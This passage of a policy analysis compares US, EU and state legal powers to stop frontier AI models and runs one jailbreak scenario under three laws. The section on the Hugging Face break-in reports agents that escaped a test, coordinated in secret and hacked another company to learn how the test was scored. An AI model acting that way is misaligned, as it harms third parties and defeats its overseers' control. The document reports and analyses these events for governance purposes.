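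Agreements between countries take even longer to prepare. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States and China will probably not accept binding limits until a crisis changes their minds. It proposes that diplomats draft modular agreements now, so that governments can pick the parts that fit. This approach worked for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had fully drafted an amendment years before countries were ready to adopt one in 2016.

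The paper's example of a good national response is Britain's handling of WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers across its health service in May 2017. The National Cyber Security Centre was months old, but its technical reputation let it coordinate the response. Luck also helped, because a security researcher found he could halt the spread by registering a web address that the software checked. After the attack, Britain centralised its response to such incidents. Covid-19 did far more damage, yet it led to little lasting cooperation, since governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. Governments may therefore find it hard to agree during a crisis on anything that nobody drafted beforehand.

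Governments also need to rehearse their plans and act on the results. In October 2016 British officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic, and concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of one. Fewer than half of the 22 recommendations were complete when Covid-19 arrived. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had leaked it. If Parliament had read it in 2017, ministers would have had to explain why the recommendations were unfinished.

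### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face. Nobody intended the attack, it began inside a single company, and the agents acted without human approval. This combination of features is one of eight in the hacking part of Mengesha and colleagues' library, so a planner could have rehearsed a similar incident.

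| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | An outage alerts OpenAI that its models are coordinating exploits |
| July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| August | METR, a private evaluator, publishes an independent investigation |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a federal AI task force |
| 15 October | The task force assigns an official to design a reporting process |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the attack |

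OpenAI's outage was the only known early warning, and no government agency appears to have detected the break-in before the companies did. The victim had to investigate its own systems and used a Chinese model to do so, according to the five senators who wrote to the administration in August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Officials would have needed to know this at once, because agents seeking a better score require a different response from agents that a foreign spy has hijacked. METR, a private organisation, provided this information weeks later, with OpenAI's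 cooperation.

Federal officials could have done little quickly, even with perfect information. The agents were in a test, so there was no product to recall and no foreign customer to cut off. The Defense Production Act might have let officials demand records. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and nobody had told the agents to break into any. No statute clearly allowed an official to order OpenAI to stop the test. By Mengesha and colleagues' standard, containment was necessary in July, but the government couldn't carry it out.

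The government took at least 76 days after the break-in to assign an official to design a reporting process. Agencies may have helped in private during that time, and OpenAI ended the attack without a government order. But the public depended on the company to notice the attack, stop it and let outsiders investigate. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain agents that summer (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). The British case shows that expanding government testing carries a risk, because a public laboratory can also let an agent out.

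### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

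The government now has named officials responsible for the problem, which it lacked in June. But none of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and issued the June order. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can coordinate agencies, but it can compel a company only through an agency's powers.

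The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

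At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also asked the president's science advisers for a report covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

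Michael got the job of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He knows the technology and the military's needs. But he was also the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, so the company now has to report its mistakes to a system designed by its main opponent. Anthropic reported the visa applications voluntarily, but a company that expects an official to use a report against it will be tempted to describe the next incident as minor. The task force may have seen this problem. If Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* is right, the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. Sending the reports to someone who had no part in the dispute would also help.

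By 5 December, the task force had agreed deadlines for Trump's accord with the companies but produced little else of substance. The most practical guidance came from NIST, the NSA and CISA, which the day after the task force's first meeting issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. On 12 November a US AI task force, presumably this one, discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The science advisers' report has apparently not appeared, and no one has announced an exercise.

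### Building options without inviting misuse

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the broadest argument for preparing now. Winter and Bullock accept that governments predict technology badly and should avoid heavy rules for now. But if AI may transform society within ten years, and if it takes years to hire experts and set up secure testing, a government that waits for certainty will be too late. They would have governments spend almost without limit on this capacity. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worthwhile, because so much depends on the other 5%. Companies also have a reason to support preparation, since an unprepared government might regulate more harshly if it became alarmed.

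Some options also disappear if nobody protects them. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once such a model is widely available, controlling it means monitoring a huge number of small computers. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so governments could start to track it fairly cheaply.

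Officials could use a standing plan when it isn't warranted. Since the 1950s American officials have kept draft presidential orders ready for a nuclear attack or a similar disaster. Declassified records show that early versions provided for censorship and for detaining people the government considered dangerous. No president is known to have signed one, so the drafts aren't evidence of misuse. But the current versions are secret, so the public can't tell what a president could do with them. China's system raises a similar concern. A public AI service there must pass a security assessment that also checks whether the service upholds "core socialist values", and a government could use that kind of assessment to suppress criticism.

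Winter and Bullock's argument is strongest for staff, laboratories and information. If these turn out to be unnecessary, taxpayers lose some money. The argument is weaker for a standing power to shut models down, because officials would decide when to use it and other people would suffer if they misused it. Barnett's full plan goes further. It includes restrictions on AI research and might require regular interviews with researchers, which would give a hostile government a list of people to intimidate. Tracking large data centres now would keep much of his option open without those restrictions or interviews.

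A government can misuse emergency powers whether or not it has planned for them. Lutnick acted without a plan in June, and his order had no end date or outside review, both of which a plan can require. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to come into force only under conditions defined in advance, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Publishing the scenarios would also help. Mengesha and colleagues think this is safe because their scenarios come from public sources and describe what a government must do, not how to carry out an attack.

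Exercises could test whether the plan can be misused as well as how quickly it works. The organisers could give the players a scenario in which the White House telephones to demand the shutdown of a harmless model, made by a company that the president has just attacked on television. If the plan's rules allow the players to shut the model down, the plan needs a rule that would prevent it.

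## How existing and proposed laws compare

A rule against shutting down a harmless model binds officials only if it is written into law. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted several more. Some of these laws and bills let officials stop a model, while others only require its developer to disclose information.

### The European Union's powers

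The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so it could not have used the Act against Fable 5 in June. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default are those above the Act's compute threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

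Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to source code. Under Article 93 it can then "request" that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This request is close to an order, because if the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

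The developer's procedural rights come from an EU regulation on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, which stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

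This is much more than Anthropic had in June, but the Act has gaps. It sets no end date for restrictions and doesn't clearly require them to be published. It is also vague about what evidence a recall requires. The Commission can request mitigation for a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 lists recalls separately, without that condition. A developer could argue that a recall requires at least as much evidence because it is harsher, but no court has decided this.

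The first test may come soon, as Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. This was after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. After opening an investigation, the Commission would still have to take several more steps before it could impose a restriction.

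Britain has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute has no statutory power to stop a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they find and reduce severe risks. The state laws follow this approach.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, restrictions and risk assessment results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI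 safety law*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to withdraw a model.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban, so New York will also rely on disclosure and fines.

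The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois bills that pass by the end of May normally take effect the following January, so the law's requirements should begin at about the same time as New York's. An audit can catch a developer that does not follow its own framework, but it is less useful when the framework itself is weak.

### Four proposals in Congress

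In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety reports and undergo audits by private verifiers licensed by CAISI, and fined them $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft does not appear to have let any official stop a model. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

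Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This version does let the government stop a model. Trahan revised the bill in November, and two rival bills appeared at the start of December.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much a developer would have to do before release.

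- **Revised FRONTIER Act.** It is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require the regulator's approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

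Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is true of early access for named customers, but MONITOR would be a large change for public launches.

If officials do nothing, a developer has to wait under an approval regime but can sell its model under an emergency power. A refused approval also lasts until the developer satisfies the regulator, so officials can block a model without renewing the refusal or showing that the danger is imminent.

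The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is narrower. Officials could use it to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs' office promises strong government oversight with due process. How well the bill protects developers will depend on its deadlines and appeals. In November, the sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the text.

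Other proposals would put the power elsewhere or limit it more. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

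### How a FRONTIER emergency order would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the emergency power in most detail. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The danger must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

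The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical test. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The order must describe the danger, the restriction and the conditions for lifting the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how.

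A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill also forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so officials cannot avoid the 45-day limit by starting again.

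Under the bill, a developer can challenge a provisional order in court only after a final one has replaced it. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the case, whereas the June order lasted only 18 days. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a company could use this exception to argue that the Secretary was punishing it for its politics. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely, but a delay of several weeks would be enough to hurt a company.

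Most of the other checks are also inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer and consults an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary also appoints and can overrule. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the Under Secretary's office. The bill creates the position in its list of definitions. The Under Secretary's office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and would then license the verifiers and receive incident reports. If it had too few staff, the Secretary would get little technical advice.

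The bill's emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. Even a telephone call might count, since the clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But an official who gave a different reason, as Lutnick did in June when he cited foreign military intelligence, could argue that the clause did not apply and use export law as before.

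The sponsors would leave routine safety judgements to private organisations. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that licensed specialists can keep up with the technology better than technical standards written into law. But each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to please its client. The threat of losing its licence for missing a serious problem would partly offset this.

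In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for standards set by the government instead, with mandatory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a different framework, observes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. That seems right for now, provided the government hires the testers.

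### The elements side by side

The table covers one law that can stop a model, one that cannot, and the most detailed proposal.

| Element | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A complaint, a scientific panel's alert or the Commission's own concern | A critical safety incident or a breach of the developer's duties | Signs of an imminent catastrophic risk, including a verifier's warning |
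| Evidence | Documents, then an evaluation if needed | Mainly the developer's own reports | A preliminary determination, then a written finding |
| Legal power | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Fines only | Suspension or restriction, backed by fines and prison |
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Attorney general, through a court | Commerce Secretary |
| Reasons | Exact grounds, given to the developer | Set out in the lawsuit | Given to the developer, with conditions for lifting the order |
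| Time limit | None | Not applicable | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Appeal | General Court | Developer defends itself in court | Hearing in the department, and a court after a final order |
| Publication | No clear duty to publish a restriction | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Final orders, renewals and the lifting of orders, with redactions |

### One jailbreak under three laws

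Suppose a large developer launches a model in 2027. Three days later, a credible company tells the authorities about a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on business software. Nobody has reported harm, and the developer thinks the warning is exaggerated. Suppose also that Congress has passed the July version of FRONTIER.

**Under EU law**, no one has to meet a deadline on the first day. The developer already has a general duty to reduce systemic risks, so it should investigate. It probably does not have to file an incident report, because the Act defines a serious incident by harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the company that found the jailbreak has built the model into its own product, it can file a formal complaint. In an extreme emergency, the Commission could try to restrict the model at once and hear the developer afterwards.

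More likely, the Commission would spend the first week asking for records and talking to the developer. It can begin an evaluation once it has consulted the board. If it proposes a restriction in the normal way, the developer has at least ten working days to answer, so the measure could take effect in about the third week. The developer can avoid a restriction by offering to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise binding. By the end of the month, the model might be on sale with better safeguards, or the evaluation might have hardly started. The Act sets no deadline for answering a warning or finishing a test, and it has no scale that matches the severity of a jailbreak to a response.

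**Under California's law**, the model stays on sale unless the developer withdraws it. The jailbreak is probably not a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, although they also count a model that deceives its developer to escape control. So the developer probably doesn't have to report the jailbreak in the first month. If the developer rewrites its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

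Under SB 53, the attorney general could investigate whether the developer had broken a promise in its framework, such as a promise to retest a model after a serious jailbreak. Proving a violation would take far longer than a month. The law has no provision for reproducing the jailbreak, warning customers or comparing the model with others. It would produce a record for a later lawsuit but would do little about the immediate danger.

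**Under FRONTIER**, the jailbreak would not count as a critical safety incident either, a term that covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still act on the first day, but only after making a preliminary determination that the jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Attacks on the software that runs hospitals might meet that test, but the bypass Amazon found in June probably would not, if Katie Moussouris described it correctly.

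The definition also does not make clear what a model's help should be compared with. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model's help does not count because a rival's model gives the same help. That wording favours the argument Anthropic made in June. But another clause seems to reject the argument, because it excludes publicly accessible information only when the information comes from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

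Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order that evening. By day 3, four congressional committees have a copy, with the preliminary reasons. The public has no right to see it. Nothing else has to happen in the first week, although the developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. If the developer also asks for a hearing on day 1, the Secretary has until day 31 to decide. The order lapses a week later unless a final order replaces it.

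The bill would require officials to show the developer "all information" on which they relied. It makes no exception for classified intelligence, so the Secretary might have to choose between revealing that intelligence and leaving it out of the case. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published a method for doing one. Nothing requires the department to publish a method, so if it never did, the Secretary could issue final orders without an assessment.

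If the jailbreak is serious but not catastrophic, FRONTIER gives the Secretary no emergency power. Officials could only ask the developer to fix it or turn to another law, as they did in June. A response ladder with milder steps, such as a required patch and a retest, would fill much of this gap.

None of the three laws gives customers advance warning or a hearing. A company like Legion LegalTech would have to sue afterwards, and FRONTIER does not specify whether anyone other than the developer may challenge an order.

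### Risky use inside companies

Laws that apply when a developer releases a model may not cover what happens earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so even a perfect approval system for new products might not have stopped them. Companies also use their strongest models in their own research for months before anyone else sees them.

The outcome of the European investigations may depend on this problem. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the agents' escapes. The Commission can fairly reply that the Act requires developers of models already on sale to assess systemic risks that stem from "development" as well as use. That reply is much weaker for a research model that the company never sold.

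Laws should cover internal use of models as well as release, but the rules for internal use should be lighter. A launch is easy to see and usually exposes far more people to a model. A regulator that tried to follow every internal experiment would need staff in every laboratory and would hold a dangerous number of secrets. California already makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. FRONTIER includes a similar duty, extends its verifiers' work to internal use and lets the Secretary restrict such use in an emergency. It would also require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if the model had never been released.

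Because a written summary depends on the developer's honesty, some legislators want outsiders on the premises. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies, and the SAFE AI draft would use government evaluators. A cheaper alternative is to protect employees who report problems, as California's law does and the June draft in Congress did. The FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized. The omission was a mistake because employees are often the only people who know how a company uses an unreleased model.

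### Delays to useful models

An approval regime such as MONITOR's delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. During the delay, hospitals and software companies go without the benefits of a better model, and defenders lose time to repair their systems. The length of the delay depends partly on how many testers the regulator has. In a hypothetical case where it can test two models at a time and each takes a month, it can finish 24 a year. If developers submit 30, six are still waiting at the end of the year, and the last of those will wait another three months. Even a small shortage of testers creates a queue that grows every year.

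If the regulator misses its deadline, one option is to let the developer release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that works this way, with a federal pre-release test that could not block a model and ended at a set time. It concluded that such a test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A regulator with too few testers would let models through unexamined, so the remedy is to hire more testers.

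Supporters of approval can also point out that it reduces the number of recalls, which do more harm than delays. They could limit the delays by requiring approval only for models that cross a published threshold of dangerous ability, so that a translation model or a slightly cheaper version of an existing model could go on sale without waiting. The argument for approval is even stronger for open models, because FRONTIER's emergency orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. The orders would not apply to strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

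Requiring approval gives politicians more opportunities for favouritism than emergency orders do. Emergency orders are rare and Congress hears about them, but an official who processes dozens of applications can deal with a friend's first. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how long each review takes, which would help expose this.

### Fifty sets of rules

Developers and many legislators worry that each state will write its own rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported FRONTIER because it offered uniform safety standards instead of fifty different sets, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A company that must prepare different reports for different states spends money on lawyers that it could spend on testing. The burden could be heaviest for a new developer that has just crossed the thresholds.

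State rules differ little so far. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York will allow 72 hours, so a company that reports everything within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. These differences matter less than what a state would lose if Congress overrode its law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

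The July bill narrowed the override of state laws to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It also dropped the three-year limit, so the override would have been permanent. It barred states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" without specifying whether the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois counted as new. Hashim and colleagues found that by December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

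State enforcement also helps if officials in Washington favour a company, because the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. The June draft would have let state attorneys general receive the confidential reports and go to court themselves. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says this was meant to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Many attorneys general are ambitious politicians, and one might sue an unpopular company to win votes, but a judge would still have to agree that the company had broken the law.

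The objection to fifty sets of rules is much stronger if states can stop models. In November California published recommendations for state safety standards, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California's proposals, like those in Congress, would allow emergency shutdowns. A developer can send different reports to different states, but it may find it hard to withdraw a hosted model from only one, just as Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in June. The strictest state could therefore decide whether a model stays available in the whole country. Congress could avoid this by giving one federal office the power to stop models, subject to quick court review, and leaving disclosure, audits and fines to any state that wants them.
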